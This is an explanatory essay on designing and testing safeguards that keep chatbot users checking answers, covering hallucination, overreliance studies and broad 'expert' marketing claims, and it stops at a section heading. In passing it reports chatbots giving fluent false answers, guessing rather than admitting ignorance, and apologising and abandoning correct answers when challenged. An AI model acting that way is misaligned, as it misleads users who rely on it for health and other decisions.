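# Keeping users' own judgement engaged when a chatbot is sold as an expert on everything: how to design and test the safeguards

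## What a human-in-the-loop safeguard for a chatbot is

In a human-in-the-loop safeguard, a person judges an automated system's output before it takes effect. With a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, which answers typed questions on almost any subject, that person is usually the user who asked the question. Companies advertise these chatbots as experts in any field, but they also warn in a line under the text box that the chatbot can make mistakes. The user has to work out which message applies to the answer on the screen. The safeguards are features a designer can add to the product, or changes to how a company sells it, that help the user do this.

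Suppose a user who takes lisinopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, has a sore back and asks a chatbot whether they can also take ibuprofen. The chatbot answers that the combination is safe for everyone. This example is invented, but the drugs and the interaction between them are real.

Ibuprofen is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID). Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor, which relaxes and widens the blood vessels. The official US label, Upsher-Smith Laboratories' *ZESTRIL (lisinopril) tablets, for oral use* (2025), warns that NSAIDs may weaken lisinopril's effect on blood pressure. It also warns that in patients who are elderly, are short of body fluid or already have poor kidney function, the combination may worsen kidney function, even to the point of acute kidney failure, though the damage is usually reversible. In Britain, the NHS's *Lisinopril* page lists ibuprofen among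 the medicines that may not mix well with lisinopril.

Patient.info's *Can I take Lisinopril and Ibuprofen together?* advises against regular ibuprofen but doesn't ban it. It recommends paracetamol instead, or the lowest dose of ibuprofen for the shortest time if ibuprofen is unavoidable. So the error is in the words "for everyone", and a user may never discover it from experience. In *Comparative effects of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs) on blood pressure*, patients on ACE inhibitors or another class of blood-pressure drug had a systolic pressure (the upper figure) about 3 mmHg higher with NSAIDs than with paracetamol, a difference too small to feel. Their doctors apparently missed it too, since the researchers found no significant change in what they prescribed.

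The user could check the answer in a few minutes by reading the leaflet in the box, opening the NHS page or asking a pharmacist, but first they have to realise that it needs checking.

### How a fluent answer comes to be false

Such an answer is usually called a hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines a hallucination as a plausible but false statement generated by a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces these errors to two stages of training.

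In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Nothing in that text carries a label of true or false. Spelling follows regular patterns, so a large model rarely gets it wrong. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern at all, and a model that has barely met the fact can only produce a date that looks like a birthday. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks: producing statements, and sorting given statements into valid and invalid. They prove that, for any model trained on error-free text,

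error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (valid statements ÷ plausible errors) − δ

where δ measures miscalibration and is small after pretraining. For birthdays the middle term is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that cannot sort true birthdays from false ones must therefore produce many false ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Real training text also contains errors and half-truths, which makes matters worse. Half-truths seem the likelier culprit in the painkiller question, since the interaction is well documented and a current model may well get it right.

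The second stage, post-training, should teach the model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests encourage guessing instead, because a right answer earns a point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. OpenAI illustrates this with two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. Counting only right answers ranks the older model first. Human raters also push models away from admitting ignorance, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes, because they tend to prefer responses that agree with them and developers train models on their ratings.

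Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of it across all inputs. OpenAI holds that it is avoidable because a model can abstain. These positions differ less than they seem to, because a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors but nobody would use it, and a chatbot that answers nearly everything will get some answers wrong.

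Chatbots' factual error rates have improved quickly. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall across fields such as law and health, the most accurate model at the start of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 68% of the questions correctly. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, which means that of the questions it did not get right, it gave a wrong answer to only 4% and a partial answer or none to the rest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports substantially fewer factual errors than the previous model made on conversations that users had flagged for errors, though such conversations do not show how often the model errs in ordinary use. An older OpenAI chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, from August 2025, does cover ordinary use. It found at least one major incorrect claim in 11.6% of responses from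 the standard GPT-5 model and in 4.8% from the version that reasons before answering. Rarer errors are good for users, but they also mean longer runs of right answers, during which checking finds no errors and the habit of checking probably fades.

The wording of a chatbot's answer offers little help in judging whether it is right, because the same process produces right and wrong answers. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, they got three different titles, all plausible but wrong. Models have some internal signal of their uncertainty, but the text does not necessarily reflect it. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu's synthesis of about 50 papers for Microsoft, reports that readers often take fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy.

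### The operator and the user

"Human in the loop" usually refers to someone whose job is to review a system's output, such as a hospital pharmacist who goes through the drug interaction alerts from the hospital's software. The pharmacist knows the drugs, has the patient's record open and answers for mistakes. After some months, the pharmacist also knows where the software tends to go wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on chatbots that organisations offer to customers, patients and others, uses the term in this sense, for review before an output reaches the user. It treats warnings, source citations and uncertainty cues separately, as measures that shape what the user does with the output.

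A consumer chatbot answers in seconds and nobody reviews the answer first, so the user is the only check. Users have no training in this task and come to solve a problem, such as a backache. They may ask about a tax form the next day, so they have little chance to learn the chatbot's weaknesses in any one field. They also mostly ask about subjects they don't know, where they are least able to spot an error.

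A randomised study by Bean and colleagues, summarised by Blanchard and colleagues, illustrates how much can go wrong when untrained users work with a good model. The 1,298 participants worked through ten medical scenarios, some using a language model and others using whatever they normally would. The models on their own identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using these models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the participants without them. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old by now, so the absolute numbers have dated. The gap is harder to dismiss, because the models already did well alone and better ones would not obviously close it.

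Training does not guarantee that people will check a chatbot's output either. Courts in several countries have sanctioned lawyers for filing AI-generated citations to cases that do not exist, even though lawyers have the skill and the duty to check their citations.

### From scepticism to reliance

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between scepticism, verification and reliance, which studies often treat as one thing. They also split verification in two, because a person can check an answer and still miss the error. This gives four steps in sequence, and the painkiller question can go wrong at any of them.

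Scepticism means recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Something in the answer can trigger it, such as a sweeping claim like "safe for everyone". The subject can also trigger it, if the user knows, for example, that drug interactions call for care. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared riskier with safer subjects, so this second trigger is plausible but untested. The link fails if the user reads a clear, friendly answer and takes the ibuprofen without questioning it.

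A sceptical user may still not attempt verification. The leaflet went out with the packaging, the pharmacy is shut and the back hurts now.

Users who try to check an answer can also miss the error. Some will ask the chatbot whether it is sure. This is a poor test, as Passi and colleagues report that language models often apologise and change their answers when challenged, even when the first answer was right. Others will find a page on lisinopril's side effects and stop reading before the part about other medicines. A user who finds the right line on the NHS page learns only that the two drugs "may not mix well", and still has to decide whether that contradicts the chatbot.

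Reliance, the last link in the chain, is whether the answer determines what the user believes or does. A user may still rely on an answer after a check has shown it to be wrong, for instance by deciding that the leaflet is over-cautious and the chatbot may be right. Liu and colleagues logged 77 people working with a chatbot whose answers contained planted, plausible falsehoods, and found that the people who overrelied most sometimes accepted a falsehood despite hesitating over it. A user who dislikes chatbots may also skip earlier steps and reject the answer without checking anything, and would be right in this case only by luck.

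*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes trust as a psychological state, a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects well of another, and reliance as what a person does. The two often rise and fall together, but not always when people are in a hurry or the stakes are high. Someone who thinks little of chatbots may follow one's advice at midnight because no other help is available, while a user who thinks highly of them may still ring a pharmacist if the question involves their kidneys. A safeguard that lowers trust may therefore leave behaviour unchanged.

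### Overreliance, underreliance and appropriate reliance

Whether reliance is good or bad depends on the answer. Passi and colleagues set out the possibilities in a two-by-two matrix, shown here filled in for the painkiller question.

| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** ("avoid regular ibuprofen; paracetamol is generally safer") | Appropriate reliance: the user buys paracetamol | Underreliance: the user ignores the advice and takes ibuprofen daily |
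| **Answer is wrong** ("safe for everyone") | Overreliance: the user takes ibuprofen daily | Appropriate reliance: the user asks a pharmacist first |

A designer has to watch both rows, because a warning that scared users into rejecting every answer would eliminate overreliance but make the chatbot useless.

Passi and colleagues point out that the matrix assumes somebody knows which answers are right, and that every answer is wholly right or wholly wrong. "Safe for everyone" is hard to classify that way, because the combination does some users no harm. Fok and Weld, whose work they discuss, propose judging the user's policy instead of the single outcome. If a person is right 60% of the time on a task and the system 99.999% of the time, following the system is sensible even on the rare occasion when it errs. This approach is fair to users, but it requires them to know how accurate the chatbot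 is on the kind of question they are asking, and few do. It also compares the chatbot with the user's unaided judgement, whereas the real alternative for the painkiller question is a leaflet in the bathroom cabinet.

### Automation bias before chatbots

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking and judging for oneself. Researchers found it in aviation and medicine long before chatbots. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Parasuraman and Riley named two opposite failures in the use of automation in 1997: misuse (overreliance) and disuse (underreliance). Later work on "algorithm aversion" examined disuse and showed that people may ignore accurate recommendations, for example after seeing the system err.

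Some researchers attribute overreliance to how people think. Others attribute it to design, because an interface without friction, or an organisation that treats the system as an authority, gives users the impression that nobody needs to check its output. Both explanations also apply to chatbots. But older aids mostly did one job, and others could check the results afterwards against a standard. A chatbot answers questions about drugs, contracts and marriages in the same assured prose, and Ibrahim and colleagues warn that this breadth can create an illusion of competence in everything.

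### The kinds of safeguard

A designer can intervene at several points along the chain:

- Marketing claims that match what the chatbot can do, so that users do not arrive already convinced.
- A rule for picking out the answers that need a human check, since nobody will check them all.
- Warnings, either general (the same for every answer) or targeted at the questions or passages most likely to be wrong; the general kind had the weakest and most mixed effects in the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed.
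- Confidence signals, which show how likely an answer, or a part of it, is to be right.
- Sources that the user can open and compare with the answer.
- Verification prompts, which invite or require a check, and cognitive forcing functions, which make the user think before accepting advice, for example by asking for the user's own answer first.
- A tone and conversational habits that do not dress up a guess as expertise.

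## Check what the marketing claims and what users take from it

A user may have heard that a chatbot is an expert on everything long before asking it about ibuprofen, so a designer who wants that user to check the answer should start by finding out what the company has promised.

The simplest way to check the marketing is to list every claim a user could meet in launch speeches, product pages, app-store text, advertisements and feature names. Each entry should record the claim's exact words, its date, the subjects it covers and any evidence the company offers. It should also include the company's own warning on the same point and where a user would see it. Feature names are easy to overlook, but users see a menu item labelled "Health" on every visit, while few ever read a launch page.

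Short interviews with a few users will show what they have taken from the marketing. The interviewer can ask what the chatbot is good at, then ask for a question it would probably get wrong. Users who can answer only the first question haven't learned any of the product's limits.

### What OpenAI promised for GPT-5

In August 2025 OpenAI made its new model, GPT-5, the default in ChatGPT. At the launch, chief executive Sam Altman compared using it to talking to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything, any area you need, on demand", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI releases hotly anticipated GPT-5 update* (2025). Fortune (2025) quoted another promise from the launch, "the best answer, every time". OpenAI's launch page, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), offered everyone "expert-level intelligence" and likened the chatbot to a helpful friend with a PhD-level mind.

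The evidence on the launch page is narrower. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on knowledge work from more than 40 occupations and found it comparable to or better than experts in "roughly half the cases". That is a strong result, since an expert compared with an equally good colleague would win or tie about half the time, or somewhat more. But it is an average across many kinds of work, and users can't tell whether their own question is one where GPT-5 matches an expert.

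Most users also did not get the model OpenAI tested. OpenAI ran its evaluations at high reasoning effort, which it describes as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience. In everyday use, software decided whether a question went to a quick model or a slower reasoning one, and users who reached their limit got a smaller version. The painkiller question is short and looks easy, so it could well have gone to the quick model, which made more errors than the reasoning model in OpenAI's figures.

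OpenAI's warnings appear elsewhere. According to Inside Telecom's *How to Correct ChatGPT When It's Wrong*, the notice under the text box reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info". OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* advises users to treat ChatGPT as "a first draft, not a final source" and lists typical errors, such as wrong dates, invented studies and overconfident answers to complex questions. The Free Press Journal's *Use ChatGPT As Second Opinion, Not Primary Source* reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told an interviewer that OpenAI would keep advising people to double-check until the product was "provably more reliable than a human expert across all domains".

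Altman's speech and these warnings call for different behaviour, although both can be true, since experts make mistakes too. People consult an expert largely to avoid working out the answer themselves, and someone who believes the speech has little reason to look for the help page.

### Claims by other companies and for health products

A month before OpenAI compared ChatGPT's ability to an academic degree, Elon Musk called Grok, the chatbot built into X, "better than PhD level in everything", according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*.

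The claims of 2026 are more often about tasks, but they are just as broad. OpenAI's announcement of its September model, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, opens with "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you". Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) promises software agents that keep the user up to date on "any topic, task or project". Google is claiming breadth rather than expertise, but a user may not notice the difference. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026) puts a two-word warning about another product, "Check responses", in a footnote about countries, age limits and subscriptions.

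Health products should have their own entries because both the claim and the warning are more specific. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a separate space in ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records. More than 260 physicians worked with OpenAI on the product and gave feedback on the model's answers over 600,000 times. OpenAI calls the result "support that people can trust", but also says on the page that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The page gives no error rate, so readers have to judge the answers by the physicians' involvement.

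The product may still answer the painkiller question better than an ordinary chat would, because the user's records could show the lisinopril. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a June announcement about a newer model, also reports that the model is better at asking for relevant context and explaining uncertainty. But the announcement's headline promise is "frontier health intelligence" for more people.

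Laid side by side, the entries look like this:

| Claim | The company's own qualification | What the user still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything" (Altman, August 2025) | "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info" | Which information is important |
| "expert-level intelligence" for everyone (GPT-5 launch page) | As good as experts or better in "roughly half the cases" | Which half this question belongs to |
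| "support that people can trust" (ChatGPT Health) | "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" | Whether taking ibuprofen for a sore back counts as treatment |
| "any topic, task or project" (Google's agents) | "Check responses" (footnote on another product) | What to check them against |

### How a claim of general expertise could lower scrutiny

People rely on credentials because they can't test an expert's knowledge themselves. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) cites research showing that audiences use credentials, role labels and institutional ties to decide whether a source is qualified. This works fairly well with human experts, partly because a credential covers a limited field. A pharmacist's registration covers medicines, so a customer who gets advice from her about inheritance tax knows to be careful. A doctorate is narrower still. A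 chatbot sold as a "PhD-level expert in anything" offers the reassurance of a credential without the limit, so users never reach a subject outside its claimed expertise, where they would know to start doubting it.

Broad claims also encourage people who trust a chatbot in one field to trust it in others. The BBC reported that Altman told journalists GPT-3 had felt like a high school student, GPT-4 like a college student and GPT-5 like a PhD-level expert. School levels work for describing people because people's abilities tend to rise together. For example, someone who can solve a hard physics problem can almost certainly do long division.

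Language models are less predictable. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied how people who have seen an answer to one question predict the answer to another. They collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 tasks. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models' abilities did not match those patterns. When mistakes mattered a lot, a more capable model could do worse on the questions people chose to give it, because its successes had led them to trust it on questions it got wrong.

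Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested the effects of this unevenness in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants with the model completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without it. On a task the researchers chose because it was beyond the model's abilities, consultants with the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. The result shows that skilled professionals failed to notice when they had reached one of the model's weak spots, although newer models could probably do that task and may be weak in other places.

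The successes that users remember probably make this worse. Suppose the user with the sore back asked the same chatbot for a spreadsheet formula last week, saw at once that it worked, and came away impressed. If the chatbot now gives a wrong answer about ibuprofen, the user may never find out. People are likely to build their trust in fields where errors are obvious and then rely on it in fields where errors are hidden.

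### What experiments on descriptions of AI found

A description can change what people expect from a system that does nothing. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) told people that an AI would adapt word puzzles to suit them, but there was no such AI. Their first experiment recruited 369 people and analysed data from 255. One group was told that the difficulty would follow their errors, another was told that an AI would read their stress through the webcam, and a control group was told it would get no help. Only the group told about errors expected to do better than the control group, and it also rated its performance higher afterwards.

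The second experiment tested the webcam story more fairly, because each person worked both with and without the supposed AI. The analysis covered 75 of the 100 people recruited. They expected to solve 24.4 of 40 puzzles (61%) with the AI and 21.1 (53%) without it, but they solved almost the same share either way, 61.2% with it and 60.8% without. Afterwards, they still believed they had done better with the AI.

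Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tried to lower expectations as well as raise them. In a laboratory, 66 people did a letter-recognition task with another sham AI. Half read that the system was reliable and improved performance. The other half read that it was "unreliable" and "risky" and had made earlier users perform worse. Across both groups, people estimated that they would get about 142 of 200 letters right with the AI on and 130 with it off, and the negative description made no clear difference. Only 27 of the 64 people in the final sample fully believed that the AI was adapting the task, so some may have disregarded the description too.

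An online follow-up with 95 people addressed the possibility that participants had not read the description properly. Everyone got the negative version, and about half had to answer questions about it correctly before they could go on. That half no longer expected to get more letters right with the AI, but they still expected to be faster and to do better overall. People evidently bring high expectations of AI with them. A few discouraging sentences may not change those expectations, and a line under a text box that nobody has to read seems even less likely to.

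Both placebo studies measured what people believed about their own performance, but gave them no answers to accept or reject. *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023) comes closer to the chatbot user's situation. In it, 118 Berkeley students answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions across 25 academic subjects. For each question, they divided their confidence among the four options, saw advice from GPT-3.5 and then revised their numbers. Some read that the advice came from an "AI chatbot" and others that it came from an "expert".

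Zhang measured the weight each student gave to the advice:

weight on advice = (confidence after − confidence before) ÷ (1 − confidence before)

where confidence means the probability the student gave to the advised option. A student who moved from 40% to 70% had covered half the distance to certainty, a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.37, and the label had no significant effect on it. Among students who saw the answer without a written justification, the "expert" label changed the weight by −0.027 with a standard error of 0.059. The data therefore fit anything from a fall of about 0.14 to a rise of about 0.09. Zhang calculated that detecting an effect of the measured size would take about four times as many students.

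The comparison also differs from the one that matters for marketing, between a chatbot presented as an expert and the same chatbot presented more modestly. Unlike someone who asks a chatbot about ibuprofen, the students in Zhang's study saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn how good the adviser was and ignore the label.

Zhang also found that students gave the advice about 6 percentage points more weight in subjects they were uncomfortable with, where mistakes are hardest to spot. Those who knew that the adviser was a chatbot underrated its accuracy in 10 of the 25 subjects and overrated it in one, elementary mathematics. Overall they trusted it too little, giving its advice less than the weight of 0.61 that would have produced the best score. Marketing that persuaded them to trust it more could have improved their results in most subjects but worsened them in elementary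 mathematics.

Landrum and colleagues tested labels for health advice with a much larger sample of 1,502 US adults. Participants saw three conversations in which a person got advice about eating eggs on a cholesterol diet, chest discomfort or freezing eggs for later pregnancy. They read that the advice came from a licensed nurse, from an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or from ChatGPT, described as a general tool not built for clinical use. They rated the credibility of the human nurse's advice 3.53 on a scale from 1 to 5, the AI nurse's 3.13 and ChatGPT's 3.21. The difference between the two AI sources was not statistically significant.

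The specialist title did not make the AI nurse more credible on average, but it may have worked on some people. Participants who were more sceptical of conventional medicine tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent (a weak correlation of 0.18), while Landrum and colleagues found no such link for ChatGPT. If this finding holds up, a medical-sounding name would appeal most to the people who are least likely to call a doctor.

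The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. Participants found advice that fitted common expectations more credible than accurate advice that went against them, and the gap was larger for chest discomfort (0.48 points) than for diet (0.20). The false answer about ibuprofen has this advantage because most people already think a painkiller sold without a prescription is harmless. But participants were rating advice to a fictional person, so we can't tell from the study how many would have acted on a wrong answer.

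### How strong the case against expert marketing is

The conclusion that expert marketing causes overreliance is inferred from separate findings, because none of these four experiments varied a real marketing claim and then counted the wrong answers people accepted. Kosch and colleagues showed that a description can raise expectations, and in Zhang's exploratory analysis, students gave a chatbot's advice about 6 points more weight for every 10 points of accuracy they believed it had. A claim that raises people's estimate of a chatbot's accuracy should therefore make them accept more of its answers, including the wrong ones.

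The weak point in this argument is the assumption that a claim raises that estimate. The labels in the Zhang and Landrum experiments made little or no difference on average, and the negative description that Kloft and colleagues used in the laboratory also had little or no effect. Perhaps people pay little attention to how a company describes its AI, or perhaps they have already seen years of publicity, so one more sentence adds nothing. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations with an experiment lasting a few minutes, because it is now hard to find a comparison group that has never heard of ChatGPT. People may also stop checking for reasons unrelated to marketing, as in the "cognitive surrender" that Shaw and Nave describe.

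So the inference is plausible but weakly supported. It is enough to justify correcting an overbroad claim, which costs little and may also spare the company legal trouble, but not leaving out other safeguards in the hope that better marketing will make users check the chatbot's answers.

The companies can fairly reply that models now do expert work on many tasks. The GPT-6 Astra announcement reports record results on tests of computer work across professions and on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. Marketing that played down such a model would also mislead people, and Zhang's students show that distrust has drawbacks. The word "expert" is often defensible, but "anything" is much harder to defend because even the best models miss many questions on Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall. Turley has acknowledged part of this problem, saying that OpenAI has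 to "prove that the model is really good" as well as make it so, according to The Decoder.

### Rewriting a broad claim

A narrower claim needs a limit that users can recognise. Describing the kinds of question that cause trouble is more useful than dividing by subject, because a chatbot can explain correctly what lisinopril does and still get wrong who can take ibuprofen with it. OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* describes such questions. It warns that false answers are more likely when a question is ambiguous, when the details are very complex or specific, and when the answer depends on recent information.

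With that material, Altman's "PhD-level expert in anything" could become:

> ChatGPT can explain most subjects, and it does many professional tasks as well as people who do them for a living. It is more likely to be wrong if your question is vague, if the answer depends on exact details or if the facts have changed recently. It may also lack relevant facts about you, such as your illnesses and medicines. Those answers are worth checking before you act on them.

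The opening sentence keeps the selling point, but the company should be able to support it with a test of the model most users get, at its ordinary settings. The warning about personal details covers cases like the painkiller question, where the right answer depends on who is asking. Users who have read it have reason to be suspicious of "safe for everyone".

A launch speech or an app-store listing has less room, but it could say "Expert help with many tasks. Check exact details and anything about your own health." This puts the limit next to the claim, where a reader is less likely to miss it than on a help page. The weak points will change with each model, so the company should repeat the tests and revise the wording at every release.

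## Find out how far users give up their own judgement

To tell whether a safeguard works, a designer needs a baseline, meaning a measurement of what users do with the chatbot's answers before any safeguard is added. Suppose a designer puts a warning next to the painkiller answer, and 60 out of 100 test users still accept that ibuprofen is "safe for everyone". The warning seems to have helped if 80 out of 100 accepted it before, but it made no difference if 60 did.

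The baseline should measure how users respond to the chatbot's right answers as well as its wrong ones. It should also measure how people do without the chatbot, because some would have made the same mistake alone. Two sets of experiments from 2026 provide rough figures. In both, the researchers controlled the chatbot's answers so they could see how people responded to wrong ones.

### Puzzles with an assistant that is sometimes wrong

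In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each has a wrong answer that comes to mind at once and a right answer that takes a little work. In the test's best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

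Some participants could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) in a chat built into the survey, but they were free to ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

The first study took place in a university laboratory with 359 people, 238 of whom had an assistant. Those 238 consulted it on just over half of the problems. When they did, they accepted 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

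People without the assistant solved 45.8% of the problems. People with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right, 25 percentage points more. When it was set to be wrong, they solved 31.5%, 14 points less (15 in the paper's abstract). These averages include problems on which people never opened the chat, so the effect was probably larger when they did.

The 79.8% acceptance rate overstates the assistant's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without it. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Shaw explains that people generally give either the tempting answer or the right one. Someone who had already thought of "10 cents" before reading it in the chat still counts as having accepted the assistant's answer. The 14-point loss is a better measure of the harm the assistant did.

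The assistant also made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong. People with it rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, against 65.3% for those without it. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to receive more wrong answers from it.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, which they define as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, where a person hands over a limited task, such as doing a sum on a calculator, but keeps control of the reasoning. They attribute surrender to fluent, confident answers, which remove the feeling of doubt that would normally make someone stop and think.

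That may be right, but the experiments recorded whether people accepted an answer, not how closely they examined it. A participant who worked through the assistant's explanation and found it convincing looks the same in the data as one who copied the number.

### Time pressure, pay and feedback

Two further studies tested whether circumstances change this. The table gives the share of the assistant's answers that people accepted when they consulted it.

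| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per problem | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

In Study 2, about half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds for each problem. The time limit lowered their accuracy, from 46.9% to 32.6% on the one problem that everybody did without the assistant. But they accepted about as many of the assistant's wrong answers as participants without the limit. When Shaw and Nave pooled their studies, they did find more surrender under time pressure, though the result was only just statistically significant.

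Whether the assistant was right mattered about as much with the time limit as without it. Among people who used it at least twice, those with the time limit solved 71.3% of the problems when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong, compared with 80.0% and 20.4% for those with unlimited time. Someone whose back hurts at midnight may also have much to gain from a good answer but little time to notice a bad one.

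In Study 3, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every problem whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, about twice the share rejected by the group without pay or feedback, and accepted slightly more of its right ones. So they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than just becoming more suspicious, which is what a designer wants from a safeguard.

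Even so, these careful people accepted more than half of the wrong answers. They solved 45.5% of the problems on which the assistant was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they had no assistant.

Shaw and Nave combined pay with feedback, so we can't tell whether the pay or the feedback helped. This matters to designers, who may be able to give users feedback but can hardly pay them to be careful. Feedback also had little time to work, since the assistant was faulty on only about three of the problems each person saw. After fifty such problems, people might have learned to check its answers, or they might have stopped using it.

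Across all three studies, with 1,372 people and 9,593 answers, people who consulted the assistant and got a wrong answer accepted it 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and found the right answer 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the problem wrong 7.1% of the time. These figures combine ordinary conditions with time pressure and pay, so the 75–80% in the table is the better guide to how people behave without time pressure or pay.

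People who trusted AI more accepted more of its wrong answers. People who enjoy thinking hard, or who did well on a short intelligence test, accepted fewer. A company whose marketing attracts AI enthusiasts may therefore have more users who accept errors than these averages suggest.

### Film questions with an assistant that is nearly always wrong

The puzzles had no "I don't know" option, but a person who can't judge whether ibuprofen is safe would do well to suspend judgement (decline to answer until they know more). *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) used suspension of judgement as its main measure in five experiments, with 3,132 participants in total, recruited online.

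All participants got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose details that few people write about online, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash from the Chinese company StepFun, got nearly all of the questions wrong. Participants could type an answer, write "I don't know" or leave the box blank.

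In Study 1a, people who could put each question to the live model declined to answer 6% of the time, compared with 36% for people without it. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in Study 1b the researchers replaced it with answers it had given earlier. People then declined 3% of the time with AI and 44% without it.

Study 2 added a confidence rating from 0 to 100 after each question. It also added payments for half the participants, who won 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Study 3 dropped the confidence ratings and reminded people of the payments at every question. Study 4 was like Study 3, except that the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question.

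| Study | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (advice unasked) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
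| 4 (advice unasked) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with the AI gave more answers but got fewer right, so the AI must have led some of them away from answers they would otherwise have got right. In Study 2, when no money was at stake, people with the AI had an average confidence of 75.9, against 29.6 for people without it.

Press reports have mixed up results from different studies. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) puts the 44% and 3% from Study 1b beside accuracy figures of 27% and 9%, which are averages for the groups without money at stake in Studies 2 to 4.

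Money helped a little. It cut the number of questions, out of six, on which people asked for advice from 5.4 to 4.9 in Study 2 and from 5.3 to 4.5 in Study 3. Accuracy with AI rose by 5 to 7 points in all three studies. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would make people decline more often, with a smaller increase when they had AI, but they found no sign of this difference.

Among people with AI, money had no clear effect on declining in Study 2, which explained the payments once at the start. It raised declining by about 6 points in Studies 3 and 4, which restated the payments at every question. The studies differed in other ways too, but the pattern suggests that a reminder works better at the moment of decision than on a welcome screen.

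In Study 4, people who had not asked for AI advice stopped saying "I don't know" just as readily as people who had. This matters to anyone designing a search page or a writing tool, where AI answers often appear without a request.

### Whether the participants were wrong to follow the advice

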